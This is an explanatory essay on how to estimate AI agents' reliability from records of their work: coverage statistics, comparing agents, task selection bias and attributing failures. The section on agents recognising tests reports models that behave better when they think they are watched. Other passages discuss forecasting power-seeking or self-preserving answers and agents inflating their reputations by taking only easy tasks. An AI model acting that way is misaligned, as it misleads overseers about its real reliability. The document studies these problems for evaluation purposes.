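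METR has since added longer tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) contains METR's latest update, published on 20 November. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but that models remain weaker at tasks that require judgment. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful.

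In OpenAI's records of real work, success fell more slowly with task length than a constant hazard predicts. The company's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often its agents complete research tasks without help. In October 2026 they succeeded on 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight. A constant hazard would have given about 21% for the longer tasks. In March the agents succeeded on 23% of the shorter tasks and 13% of the longer ones, compared with a predicted 5% for the latter. However, researchers choose which tasks to hand over, and they may delegate a long one only when it looks easy. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that changes in what researchers delegate may explain part of the improvement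 since March.

Agents in these companies also succeed less often than test results would suggest. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam estimates that agents reach 80% success on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting in the agents' favour for unclear instructions and faulty tools. The task lengths extrapolated from METR's tests are 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI.

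The kind of work may matter as much as its length. OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run its models. If the small firm's assistant completed hundreds of one-hour purchasing jobs without a mistake, the owner would still know very little about how it would handle a month of hiring.

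## Checking whether past cases cover the work to come

Suppose the refund agent has handled 10,000 requests from individual travellers and almost none of them went wrong. Then a tour operator cancels forty seats bought under a group contract. The agent's record is little help in predicting how it will handle this request, because nothing in the record resembles it. *Coverage* is how closely recorded episodes resemble the work the agent will get next, and a large record can have poor coverage.

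### The chance of an unseen type of task

The *Good–Turing estimate* gives the chance that the next task will be of a type the record doesn't contain. Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed it while breaking German ciphers in the Second World War. The estimate is

*N*₁ ÷ *n*

where *N*₁ is the number of types that appear exactly once in the record and *n* is the number of episodes.

If 12 types of refund request appear exactly once among the 10,000, the chance that the next request is of an unseen type is about 12 ÷ 10,000, or 0.12%. At 400 requests a day, the airline should expect one roughly every two days. If the general assistant has completed 500 tasks and 180 types appear exactly once, the chance that its next task is of an unseen type is about 180 ÷ 500, or 36%.

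This works because an episode whose type appears exactly once in the record would have been new to someone who had seen all the others. *N*₁ ÷ *n* is the share of such episodes, and the next task is in almost the same position. A type that makes up a proportion *p* of the work has a chance of *np*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹ of appearing exactly once in *n* episodes. Adding this up over all types and dividing by *n* gives the sum of *p*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹, which is the chance that an episode is of a new type after *n* − 1 others.

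The estimate is uncertain relative to its size when *N*₁ is small. If eight other types of refund request appeared exactly twice, a standard approximation gives a 95% interval of about 0.02% to 0.22%. If 60 of the assistant's types appeared exactly twice, its interval would be 30% to 42%.

The method also fails when no type appears exactly once. *Confidence Intervals Using Turing's Estimator* (2025) points out that the estimate and the usual interval then both shrink to zero, although new types may still exist. In that case the airline can use the rule of three. If none of its latest 3,000 requests was of a new type, the chance that the next one will be is probably below 0.1%.

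*Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) notes that no estimate of this kind is reliable for every possible population. In practice, a bigger danger is that the population changes. The calculation is valid only if future tasks come from the same mix as past ones, so it can't account for changes such as the airline opening routes to a new country next month.

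### How finely to draw the types

The answer depends heavily on what counts as a type. The table shows how the same 10,000 refund requests might look under four ways of sorting them.

| How the airline sorts requests | Types that appear exactly once | Chance that the next request is of an unseen type |
|---|---|---|
| By reason, such as illness or delay | 0 | 0% |
| By reason and policy clause | 12 | 0.12% |
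| By reason, clause, currency and payment method | 640 | 6.4% |
| Every message is its own type | 10,000 | 100% |

A sensible rule is to put two tasks in the same type if success at one is good evidence of success at the other. If the agent handles illness claims equally well in euros and dollars, they don't need separate types for each currency. The airline should choose the types before it sees the results, because otherwise it could improve its apparent coverage just by merging types.

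An agent will also not necessarily fail at an unseen type of task. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) estimates the chance that the next session will contain a kind of failure nobody has seen yet, which is closer to what a tester wants to know. The researchers took 1,033 sessions from SWE-Chat, a public collection of real sessions with coding agents, and treated them as candidate failures because a model judge had given them low scores. They drew up 538 categories of failure, an average of fewer than two sessions per category.

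Their method gives an upper bound on this chance that remains valid however often testers check it, so they can stop testing once the bound is low enough. The bound was substantially tighter than those from Good–Turing methods. However, the researchers kept the 538 categories fixed so that they could compare methods fairly. Testers of a new agent would have to add categories as they found new failures, and each decision about whether a failure counted as new would affect the result.

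### What a million tool calls cover

If one firm's record has gaps, data from many firms might fill them. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls from the company's public API, through which thousands of customers run their own agents. A *tool call* is one request by a model to use a tool, for example to run code or send a message. Claude classified each call by field and scored its risk and autonomy from 1 to 10.

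Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the calls, and no other field made up more than a few per cent. About 80% came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% appeared to involve a human in some way. Only 0.8%, or about 8,000 calls, seemed irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. The data don't show whether those calls turned out well.

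Anthropic had to choose between broad data and complete sessions. It can't reliably link API calls from the same job, so it couldn't tell how one action led to another. Sampling calls also gives more weight to jobs with many steps, so coding probably makes up a smaller share of jobs than of calls. With its own product, Claude Code, Anthropic could follow whole sessions. The agent typically worked for about 45 seconds before stopping, but the longest 0.1% of turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. New users let the agent act without approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users who had completed 750 sessions.

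But people use Claude Code overwhelmingly for software. A small firm that wanted to know how agents handle hiring would find no outcomes in the broad data and very few hiring cases in the detailed data.

The published results also can't supply the *N*₁ in the Good–Turing estimate, because Anthropic protects privacy by leaving out groups of similar actions that too few customers perform. A check on coverage needs to count these rare tasks.

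A later study, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026 and shows how quickly the mix of work can change even within one product. The share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%, while the share spent on writing and data analysis rose from about 10% to 20%. A record collected in October would have contained too much debugging to represent the work in April. The study also excludes sessions that ran without a user present, which make up a substantial share of activity and are where an owner most needs a track record.

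### Varying known tasks on purpose

A tester can extend a record by varying tasks that the agent already handles, as Rabanser and colleagues did when they reworded instructions and made tools fail. The airline might list six features of a refund request, such as currency, language and payment method, and choose four values for each. That makes 4,096 combinations, but around 20 well-chosen requests can include every pair of values, an approach software engineers call *pairwise testing*. These tests could reveal that the agent miscalculates refunds when a customer paid in yen with a voucher, even if no such customer has appeared yet, but they could miss a fault that needs three conditions at once.

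The airline should keep these artificial cases out of its failure rate, because their proportions reflect the tester's choices and not customers' needs. They are more useful for finding out which features matter, and so which ones should define a type.

Varying a task can also show why an agent failed it. *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities* gives the example of an agent that fails because a website shows it a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to block automated visitors. Running the task again without the CAPTCHA would show whether the agent could do the rest of the work.

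Testers can only vary the features they think of, and they may overlook the setting the agent works in. *Benchmark Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) tested ten leading agents in one framework that combined search, coding, reasoning and tool use, and they performed substantially worse than in separate tests of each field. The general assistant's owner should therefore test purchasing tasks with the assistant's full set of tools and crowded inbox, as well as in a clean setup with only what purchasing requires.

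The owner can't draw conclusions about hiring from any number of variations on purchasing without some way to compare different kinds of work.

### Predicting success from what a task demands

In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025; published in *Nature* in April 2026), Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues proposed describing every task by the abilities it requires. Their 18 scales run from 0 (no demand) to 5 and above. Eleven measure general abilities, such as logical reasoning or understanding what other people think, and five measure fields of knowledge. The other two measure how unusual a task is and how much work it involves.

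A language model used written rubrics to rate the demands of 16,108 questions from 63 tasks on several scales. The researchers then gave the questions to 15 models and estimated each model's ability on each scale, defined as the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. If a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales and a task demands 0, 4, 1 and 0, the model will probably fail because it falls short on the second scale.

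For more precise predictions, they trained a separate statistical predictor for each model. They measured each predictor's accuracy by its *AUROC*, the chance that it gives a higher score to a randomly chosen success than to a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. They also measured *calibration error*, the average gap between predicted and actual success rates.

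| What the predictor had to predict | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 1 percentage point |
| Questions from new tasks | 0.81 | 2 percentage points |
| Questions from new benchmarks | 0.75 | 4 percentage points |

An estimate with an error of four percentage points is accurate enough to help an owner decide which tasks to supervise. It can't support a claim of 99.9% reliability, because the error is far larger than the 0.1% failure rate that claim allows.

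Zhou and colleagues attribute the decline on new benchmarks mainly to gaps in their training questions, which lacked some combinations of demands and included few very hard ones. They hope better data would remove most of the decline. Their set also contained few tasks that required a model to act and respond to the results, so it is weak evidence about agents. The ADeLe Team, which maintains the method, acknowledges that the first version predates much more powerful models and agents.

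Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, applied a similar idea to coding agents. They estimate the chance of success as

σ(model ability + scaffold ability − task difficulty)

where σ converts any number into a probability and gives 50% when ability equals difficulty. Because the model and the scaffold have separate scores, the method can predict how a known model will perform in a known scaffold that it has never used before. It did this well, with an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.93. This could help an owner carry a record over to a new scaffold, but only if other agents have already used that scaffold.

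New work was harder to predict. For new tasks from a familiar benchmark, the AUROC was between 0.76 and 0.84, compared with 0.66 to 0.73 when using only each agent's average success rate. For two new benchmarks, Ge and colleagues' best method reached 0.70 and 0.74. They call such predictions a "coarse first estimate". Some of the accuracy came from giving the predictor the correct solution and the tests for each task, which nobody has for future jobs.

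Even these figures may be too optimistic. Krsteski and Meyer (2026), in *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts*, collected results for 497 agents on 5,230 tasks from 17 benchmarks. They found that a predictor that treats every task as equally difficult still gets an AUROC of 0.715, because it separates strong agents from weak ones. Giving every task the average difficulty of its benchmark raises this to 0.806, although this predictor can't rank tasks within a benchmark by difficulty.

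They therefore measured how well predictions rank tasks within each benchmark, using a correlation where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect ranking. Their best method scored 0.40 on familiar benchmarks and 0.23 on new ones. Predictions based only on the length of the task description scored about 0.1. Zhou and colleagues' results are less vulnerable to this criticism because they made predictions for each model separately, but differences in average difficulty between benchmarks could still have improved their results.

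The scales are also hard to use in a workplace. In *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks*, Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) write that rating the demands of real jobs task by task is rarely feasible, because employees would have to rate everything they do. The researchers instead asked 410 employees in six fields how important each of 18 abilities was to their work, and compared the answers with ability profiles of six AI systems. Importance ratings don't measure how much of an ability the work requires, so the comparison can't show whether a system is good enough. The researchers recommend using it to choose which systems to pilot, much as an employer might use an aptitude test before a probationary period.

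The small firm's owner could still make modest use of the scales by having a model rate the assistant's past tasks and the ones planned for next month. If no past task rated above 2 for understanding other people's intentions, and a planned task of settling a dispute with a supplier rates 4, the owner has a specific reason to supervise that task closely.

### Forecasting rare behaviour from the worst results

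Sometimes the record covers the right kinds of task but is too small to include a rare failure. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict such failures before anyone had seen one. Because a model's replies vary, a request that gets a safe reply once may still have a one in 10,000 chance of getting a harmful one. They call this chance the *elicitation probability*.

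The researchers estimate this probability for every request in a test set and look at the riskiest ones. In their data, the highest probabilities tended to rise in a regular way as the number of requests grew. They define a score for each request,

ψ = −log(−log *p*)

where *p* is the elicitation probability. Near the top of the range, the score rises in roughly a straight line with the logarithm of the number of requests. They fit this line to the ten riskiest requests and extend it.

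Suppose the riskiest 1% of requests in a test each have at least a 10⁻⁶ probability of producing the behaviour, and the riskiest 0.1% have at least 10⁻⁴. The size of the exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. A straight line in the score means it shrinks by another third each time the number of requests grows tenfold, to 2.7 and then 1.8. The riskiest of 10,000 requests would therefore have about a 1 in 460 chance of producing the behaviour, and the riskiest of 100,000 about 1 in 60. In a test of 1,000 requests, each tried once, the behaviour would probably not have appeared.

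To check the method, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 requests for instructions on making each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest risk among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low, and so falsely reassuring, in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method based on the average spread of results.

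They also tested whether different standing instructions would lead a model to choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions. Forecasts of the highest probability of such an answer were off by an average of 5 percentage points. The error was 14 points when no instruction in the test had made the bad answer more likely than not, which is when a forecast is most useful. They note that a model's answers to multiple-choice questions may not match its behaviour in open-ended situations.

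The method is harder to apply to agents. Most of the forecasts about dangerous substances used the probability of one specific piece of text, which the researchers could calculate directly from the model. An agent's behaviour unfolds over many steps, so the airline would have to run each request repeatedly with payments switched off. Running 1,000 requests 100 times each would take 100,000 runs and still reveal little about probabilities much below 1%. Nobody could repeat the assistant's search for a new employee 100 times with real candidates.

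The forecasts also depend on future requests resembling those in the test. Jones and colleagues studied increases in the number of requests, up to about a thousandfold, but not changes in the kind of request. Someone also has to define the bad behaviour before measuring its probability, so the method can estimate how often an agent will exceed a payment limit but can't reveal a kind of harm that nobody has thought of.

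### When an agent recognises a test

Collecting more test cases doesn't help if the agent behaves differently in tests. Rao and colleagues raise this possibility in their review of monitoring methods, and developers now examine it in system cards, the technical and safety reports published with new models. Recent system cards describe models whose reasoning includes remarks that a scenario looks artificial or is probably a test. In some experiments, models misbehaved more often after researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with recognising a test. The size of the effect varies between models and tests, so researchers can't use one model's result to correct another's record.

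Suppose an agent recognises 90% of tests and never breaks a rule in those, but breaks a rule in 1% of the episodes it takes to be real. Its violation rate in tests will be 0.1%, a tenth of its rate in real work. With 100,000 tests, the 95% interval would run from 0.08% to 0.12%, which is narrow but excludes the real-work rate of 1%.

An agent can behave differently in a test without trying to deceive anyone. It may reason that a fictional customer can't lose real money, or it may follow the policy more carefully because it expects someone to grade its work. An agent can also recognise a test without mentioning it, so the lack of any mention doesn't show that it behaved as it would in real use.

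Testers can make it harder for an agent to recognise a test by building tests from real logs, with realistic names, tools and interruptions. They can also compare how the agent behaves in tests and in similar real episodes. A large difference would suggest that the agent can tell them apart, although it might have other causes, such as easier cases in the tests. Records of real work avoid most of this problem, which is a strong reason to prefer them where the risk of letting the agent do that work is acceptable.

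This check requires knowing which past episodes were real work and which were tests. Anthropic couldn't always tell them apart in the million tool calls it examined, and it suspects that many of the riskiest calls, including apparent thefts of data, came from security evaluations. An airline can avoid this confusion by labelling each episode as a test or real work when it happens.

### When more is at stake

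Even a long record of real work may consist almost entirely of episodes in which little could go wrong. In Anthropic's sample, more than 99% of actions appeared reversible. Most of that evidence would be only indirectly relevant to deciding whether to let an agent take irreversible actions.

Suppose the airline is 90% sure that its agent handles refunds of any size correctly, and thinks there is a 10% chance that the agent is reliable only for small ones. The agent then makes 10,000 correct refunds of less than $300. The airline should still be only 90% sure, because both kinds of agent would have produced that record. If the less reliable kind would mishandle half of all refunds above $5,000, five correct refunds of that size would raise the airline's confidence to 99.7%.

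A record of small refunds would not show several problems that may make an agent do worse when the stakes are high. Large payments often involve more complicated rules, and fraudsters put more effort into manipulating an agent that can send them more money. The agent's controller may also be more tempted to cheat, as in Gatta and colleagues' model, where theft became profitable only once customers entrusted enough money to the agent.

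The airline should therefore record the amount at stake in each episode and calculate a separate failure rate for each range. If it has 9,950 refunds below $300 and 50 above $5,000, it can make a strong claim about the small ones and only a weak claim about the large ones. By the rule of three, 50 large refunds without a mistake rule out only failure rates above about 6%.

Tests can add high-stakes cases without real danger, but it also matters most in these cases whether the agent recognises the test. The general assistant's owner can't safely give it a real opportunity to empty the firm's bank account, and the assistant may easily recognise an invented opportunity as a test.

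## Comparing the records of different agents

Suppose a buyer is choosing between two agents that have each attempted 1,000 tasks. Agent A succeeded on 95.2% and Agent B on 83.8%, but A no longer looks much better when the buyer sorts the tasks by difficulty.

| Tasks | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 882 of 900 (98%) | 198 of 200 (99%) |
| Hard | 70 of 100 (70%) | 640 of 800 (80%) |
| All | 952 of 1,000 (95.2%) | 838 of 1,000 (83.8%) |

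B did better on both the easy and the hard tasks. Its total is lower only because 80% of its work was hard, compared with 10% of A's. Statisticians call this kind of reversal *Simpson's paradox*.

### Giving both agents the same mix

*Standardisation* removes the effect of case mix by calculating how each agent would have done on the same mix of tasks:

standardised success rate = *w*₁ × *p*₁ + *w*₂ × *p*₂ + …

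Here *p*₁ is the agent's success rate in the first task category, *w*₁ is that category's share of the chosen mix, and so on. The shares add up to 1. On an even mix of easy and hard tasks, A scores 0.5 × 98% + 0.5 × 70% = 84%, and B scores 89.5%.

Success rates are most useful when weighted by the mix of tasks the buyer expects, much as Waymo weighted human crash rates by where its taxis drive. If 90% of the buyer's tasks are easy, B leads by only 97.1% to 95.2%. The mix can also change which agent is better. If B had succeeded on 96% of easy tasks instead of 99%, A would be the better choice for buyers with more than about 83% easy tasks.

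Each category also needs enough cases. B's lead of 5.5 points on the even mix has a 95% interval from about 0.7 to 10.3 points, and nearly all of that uncertainty comes from A's 100 hard tasks. If A had done only ten hard tasks and succeeded on seven, the interval would run from B being roughly 9 points behind A to 20 points ahead. If A had done no hard tasks, it would have no success rate for them, and the even-mix comparison could not be calculated.

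### Why this works for refunds and not for the assistant

An airline that tries out two refund agents can meet these requirements. Its policy supplies the same categories for both agents, such as illness claims or delayed flights. It can measure difficulty by features a clerk could read off the request beforehand, such as the number of bookings involved. It shouldn't count a request as hard because the agent took a long time or asked for help, since a weak agent would then have more "hard" requests and look better after the adjustment for difficulty.

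If the airline splits its 400 daily requests equally, each agent gets about 6,000 a month. Even in a category that makes up only 1% of the work, each agent still gets 60 cases.

The general assistant's owner has none of this. Suppose one firm's assistant hired a welder and another's hired a bookkeeper. Both tasks are hiring, but the difficulty of each depends on the wage offered and on who was looking for work that month. Rating the demands of each task on common scales would help compare their difficulty but wouldn't supply more cases. An assistant that finishes 17 three-week tasks a year, spread over five kinds of work, has three or four cases of each kind. The two owners may also disagree about what counts as a good hire.

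### A common test or adjusted field data

The buyer could instead give both agents the same test, so that the cases match even on features nobody thought to record. The airline could replay old requests through both agents, as it would to compare two versions of one agent. However, the customer in a replayed request can't answer new questions, and an agent may behave differently if it recognises the test.

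Adjusted field data come from real customers with money at stake, but the adjustment accounts only for recorded differences. If clerks send the most confusing illness claims to the agent they trust more, that agent will look worse on them, and standardisation won't correct for that.

A shared test also measures each model together with a scaffold, and the scaffold can change the result considerably. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026) ran nine models on nine tests of coding, web browsing, science and customer service, in 21,730 runs that cost about $40,000. Earlier testers had used the same scaffold for four or more of these models on only two of the nine tests.

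On two of the tests, the team ran the same models in a scaffold built for the task and in a general-purpose one. The specialised scaffold was more accurate in 9 of 12 comparisons on reproducing the results of scientific papers, and in 11 of 12 on fixing software bugs. The general-purpose scaffold was cheaper in 20 of the 24 comparisons.

The best scaffold also depended on the model. On a web-browsing test, Claude models did better with a scaffold called Browser-Use, and OpenAI's models did better with one called SeeAct. A tester who used only one scaffold would have favoured one company's models. Claude Sonnet 4 with Browser-Use cost $1,577 to test and GPT-5 with SeeAct cost $171, although their accuracy differed by only two percentage points.

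Kapoor and colleagues tested models from 2025, so their rankings are out of date. But they found problems in their logs that could affect any common test. One scaffold distributed with τ-bench contained examples from the test itself, so the team discarded the results from that scaffold. In eight cases on another test, agents found the correct answers online. The scores also didn't reflect differences in risk, because an agent that declined to answer got the same zero as one that leaked a user's credit card details.

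A buyer should therefore test each agent in the scaffold it will use at work, and compare costs and rule violations as well as accuracy. If one agent does better in the test and another does better in the adjusted field data, the buyer may be able to tell from the logs whether the test was unrealistic or one agent was getting harder cases.

### The public record of coding agents

The largest public record of agents' work consists of *pull requests*, or proposed changes to a software project's code. A project accepts a pull request by merging it and rejects it by closing it unmerged. *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2025) introduced AIDev, a dataset of 456,535 pull requests by five coding agents on the code-sharing website GitHub. *AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026) describes a larger release with 932,791 pull requests to 116,211 projects,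 collected up to 1 August 2025.

In the first release, popular projects accepted 76.8% of pull requests from people, 65.3% from OpenAI's Codex and 38.2% from GitHub Copilot, with the other three agents in between. Later studies found different rates and different rankings:

- Pinna, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing AI Coding Agents*, kept only closed pull requests that someone other than the creator had reviewed or commented on.
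- Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026), in *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, studied popular projects in the Python language and adjusted for differences between projects.
- Amplifying's *Coding Agents*, an online tracker, covers more recent work.

| Agent | Li and colleagues | Pinna and colleagues | Mazloomzadeh and colleagues, unadjusted | Mazloomzadeh and colleagues, adjusted | Amplifying |
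|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 65.3% | 77.9% | 90.0% | 73.5% | 87.1% |
| Claude Code | 52.5% | 71.9% | 75.8% | 84.3% | 91.5% |
| Cursor | 51.4% | 74.5% | 53.8% | 63.9% | 66.4% |
| Devin | 48.9% | 61.6% | 37.8% | 43.0% | 61.3% |
| Copilot | 38.2% | 68.0% | 69.4% | 59.6% | 80.5% |

Some of the disagreement comes from what each study counts. Li and colleagues calculated their rates over all pull requests, including undecided ones. Counting only decided pull requests would put Cursor (70.5%) ahead of Claude Code (61.6%), and Copilot (54.3%) ahead of Devin (50.3%).

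Agents' work also enters the record at different stages. LogicStar, a company that tracks merge rates, explains that Codex opens a pull request only after a person has approved the work, while Copilot opens a draft without approval. People can therefore discard Codex's worst attempts before anyone counts them. Programmers mainly use Claude Code and Cursor on their own computers, so much of those agents' work never appears as a labelled pull request. The first release had 411,621 pull requests from Codex and 1,509 from Claude Code.

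The agents also do different kinds of work, and projects accept some kinds more often than others. Pinna and colleagues found that projects accepted 84.0% of routine maintenance and 82.1% of documentation, but only 66.1% of new features and 55.4% of changes meant to improve performance. Bug fixes made up 41.6% of Copilot's work, a larger share than for any other agent. Devin's overall acceptance rate was much lower than Codex's, but its rate for writing tests was higher, at 64.7% against 59.6%.

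When the team compared agents within each type of task, only 6 of 64 comparisons were statistically significant. Many of the others had few cases, since the whole sample contained only 139 pull requests from Claude Code. Five of the six were for bug fixes, where the acceptance rate was 83.0% for Codex, 80.4% for Cursor and 45.6% for Devin. *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026) applied different filters to the same data and put Codex first for most types of task.

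Even the large gap in bug fixes may partly reflect which projects used which agent. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined agents' attempts to fix performance problems. Projects that had accepted at most 40% of earlier agent pull requests accepted 33% of these fixes, compared with 84% for projects that had accepted over 90%. A few projects can also dominate a sample. In *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (2026), one project supplied 39.3% of a pool of 19,403 pull requests.

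Adjusting for the project that received each pull request reversed the order of the top two agents in the study by Mazloomzadeh and colleagues. Projects merged 5,451 of Codex's 6,057 pull requests (90%) and 166 of Claude Code's 219 (76%), but Claude Code ranked higher after the adjustment. This lead was not statistically significant, so the study doesn't establish which of the two is better.

More data of this kind may not settle the question, because most comparisons between agents are also comparisons between projects. Russo (2026) found in *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* that only 8.3% of projects in AIDev's curated set had received pull requests from two or more of the five agents.

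The records also cover different dates. Devin's acceptance rate rose by about 0.77 percentage points a week over the 32 weeks that Pinna and colleagues studied, and its record includes months before Codex existed. In the 11 weeks when all five agents were active, Devin's rate was 68.0%, the same as Copilot's.

Acceptance is a weak measure of quality. Russo found that projects merged 57.7% of accepted agent pull requests within six minutes. Only 39.7% of all agent pull requests in the curated set received a review or comment from anyone but their author. Amplifying warns that a high merge rate with little review means the agent is merging its own work. Rejections can be misleading too. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) summarises earlier research in which most rejections in one hand-labelled sample came from reviewers abandoning the pull request, duplicates, and failing builds or tests.

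Comparing an agent with the people who use it removes some of these differences. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* cites a study in which projects merged pull requests made with Claude Code less often than other pull requests by the same authors. This comparison holds the author and project constant, but the authors may have given Claude Code different kinds of task.

### Building a good record from easy work

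An agent's case mix may be deliberate. Tomašev and colleagues point out that an agent can inflate its reputation by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks. If Agent A had refused its 100 hard tasks, its success rate would have been 98% instead of 95.2%.

Standardisation prevents an agent from gaining much by avoiding a whole category, because a buyer would notice the gap, but the agent can still choose the easier tasks within a category. Suppose half of the hard tasks are moderately hard and half are very hard, and A succeeds on 90% of the first kind and 50% of the second. If A accepts only the moderately hard ones, its success rate on "hard" tasks rises from 70% to 90% without any improvement in its ability. Its standardised rate rises from 84% to 94% and overtakes B's 89.5%.

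*Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026) notes that project maintainers assign tasks to Copilot, while Devin can explore a project's code and select tasks itself. An agent that picks tasks it is likely to finish will build a better record than an equally good agent that takes whatever people send it, even if nobody intends to skew the comparison.

### What happened when states published surgeons' results

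Surgeons faced the same incentive in the early 1990s. New York began publishing hospitals' death rates for coronary bypass surgery in December 1990 and added rates for individual surgeons in 1992. Pennsylvania began publishing both in November 1992. The states adjusted the figures for how ill patients were, so that surgeons who took difficult cases wouldn't look worse.

Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003) give reasons in *Is More Information Better?* why surgeons might avoid very ill patients despite the adjustment. Surgeons can see things that the official data omit, such as how severe a patient's diabetes is. A few unlucky deaths can also ruin a surgeon's ranking when the sample is small. And if good and bad surgeons differ most in their results with very ill patients, a bad surgeon can hide the difference by treating healthier ones. The worse of Agents A and B could do the same by taking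 easy tasks, where they differ by one percentage point, instead of hard ones, where they differ by ten.

To find out what surgeons did, the researchers compared trends among elderly patients in the two states with trends elsewhere from 1987 to 1994. They measured earlier illness by patients' hospital costs and days in hospital during the previous year. Relative to other states, this measure fell by 3.7% to 5.3% among bypass patients but did not fall among heart-attack patients. Because a heart attack is an emergency, hospitals have little choice about whom to admit, so if people in the two states had simply become healthier, the measure would probably have fallen among heart-attack patients too.

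The number of bypass operations rose, but only among healthier patients, who benefited slightly. Heart-attack patients who had already been in hospital during the previous year did worse. The share readmitted with heart failure rose by about 2.3 percentage points, from a base of 9.4%.

The report cards also had the useful effect of sending more severely ill heart-attack patients to teaching hospitals, which Dranove and colleagues used as a stand-in for high quality. But they concluded that, at least in the short run, the policy had done more harm than good. Earlier studies of New York had found dramatic improvements in care, but they included only patients who had surgery, so the apparent improvements could have come from healthier patients rather than better surgeons.

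Publication seems to have mattered, since Healthcare Economist's *Do surgeons strategically select patients to improve scores* (2012) cites two studies in which report cards changed patient selection and quality when they were public. An airline that keeps its agents' records private should therefore have less trouble than an online market where each agent's owner depends on its score. As with the shift towards teaching hospitals, clients in such a market may learn to send their hardest tasks to the best agents, which would lower those agents' raw success rates.

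### Making selection harder

Random assignment prevents agents from choosing which requests they handle. The airline can assign each new request to one of two agents at random, so that the requests each agent gets are similar on average, even in ways that nobody recorded. If one agent handles 98% of requests correctly and the other 97%, the airline needs about 3,800 requests per agent to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At 400 requests a day across both agents, that takes 19 days.

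This works only if the airline counts every request it assigned, including those the agent declined or passed to a clerk. Otherwise an agent could still improve its success rate by refusing difficult requests. But the airline shouldn't treat every handover as a failure, because it wants agents to hand over requests they can't handle. It can report the share of requests that each agent got right, got wrong and handed over, and then decide how much to penalise each handover.

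A market can't always assign tasks at random, since clients want to choose whom they hire. It could instead publish the share of offered tasks that each agent accepted. It could also measure results for everyone who needed the work done, as Dranove and colleagues did by following all heart-attack patients, not just those who had surgery. If an agent's success rate rises while clients as a whole get worse results, the agent may be turning away the people who most need help.

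Keeping a separate record for each type of task is another partial remedy. Tomašev and colleagues suggest replacing a single score with a portfolio of signed credentials, each for a particular skill. A long record of easy work would then be weak evidence of an agent's fitness for hard work. But an agent could still choose the easiest tasks of each type, and its owner might show clients only the best credentials.

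Comparing separate records also requires a shared understanding of what each one means. Chishti and colleagues, who propose a similar scheme, acknowledge that there is no standard vocabulary for describing how someone checked a result. They also recommend assigning reviewers at random, so that an agent's owner can't arrange for a friendly one.

For the general assistant, assigning jobs at random would be fair but far too slow. An owner would need about 200 jobs from each assistant to tell one that succeeds on 90% of its jobs from one that succeeds on 80%. At three weeks per job, that would take nearly twelve years. The owner could instead randomly divide small recurring jobs, such as comparing suppliers' quotes, between two assistants and learn something within months. The result would help the owner choose an assistant for purchasing, but not for recruiting staff.

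## Separating the agent's part from everyone else's

Even a fair comparison of success rates can credit or blame the wrong party. *Attribution* means deciding how much of an outcome is due to the agent and how much to people, tools, instructions or other agents. A single wrong refund could have any of these causes:

| Possible cause | How it could produce a wrong refund |
|---|---|
| Model | It misreads a clause of the policy |
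| Scaffold | It cuts off the end of a long message before the model reads it |
| Tool | The fare lookup returns an old price |
| Instruction | The policy gives two different deadlines |
| Human approver | A clerk changes a correct amount to a wrong one |
| Another agent | The agent that sorts requests files a cancellation as a delay |
| Chance | The agent gets such requests right nine times in ten, and this was the tenth |

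The airline should first check that the label is correct. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a case where a software bug had labelled a contract as compliant, so a judge counted an agent's correct report of missing tax clauses as a false alarm.

### A wrong refund, traced in minutes

Suppose the refund agent pays a customer $180 for a cancelled flight that cost $240. A clerk reads the log backwards from the payment, looking for a step that had correct inputs but produced a wrong output. The payment matches the amount the agent calculated. The calculation follows the policy but uses a fare of $180 from the lookup tool. The tool read a price table dated 1 March, but the airline had raised its fares on 3 March. The fault was therefore in the program that should have updated the table.

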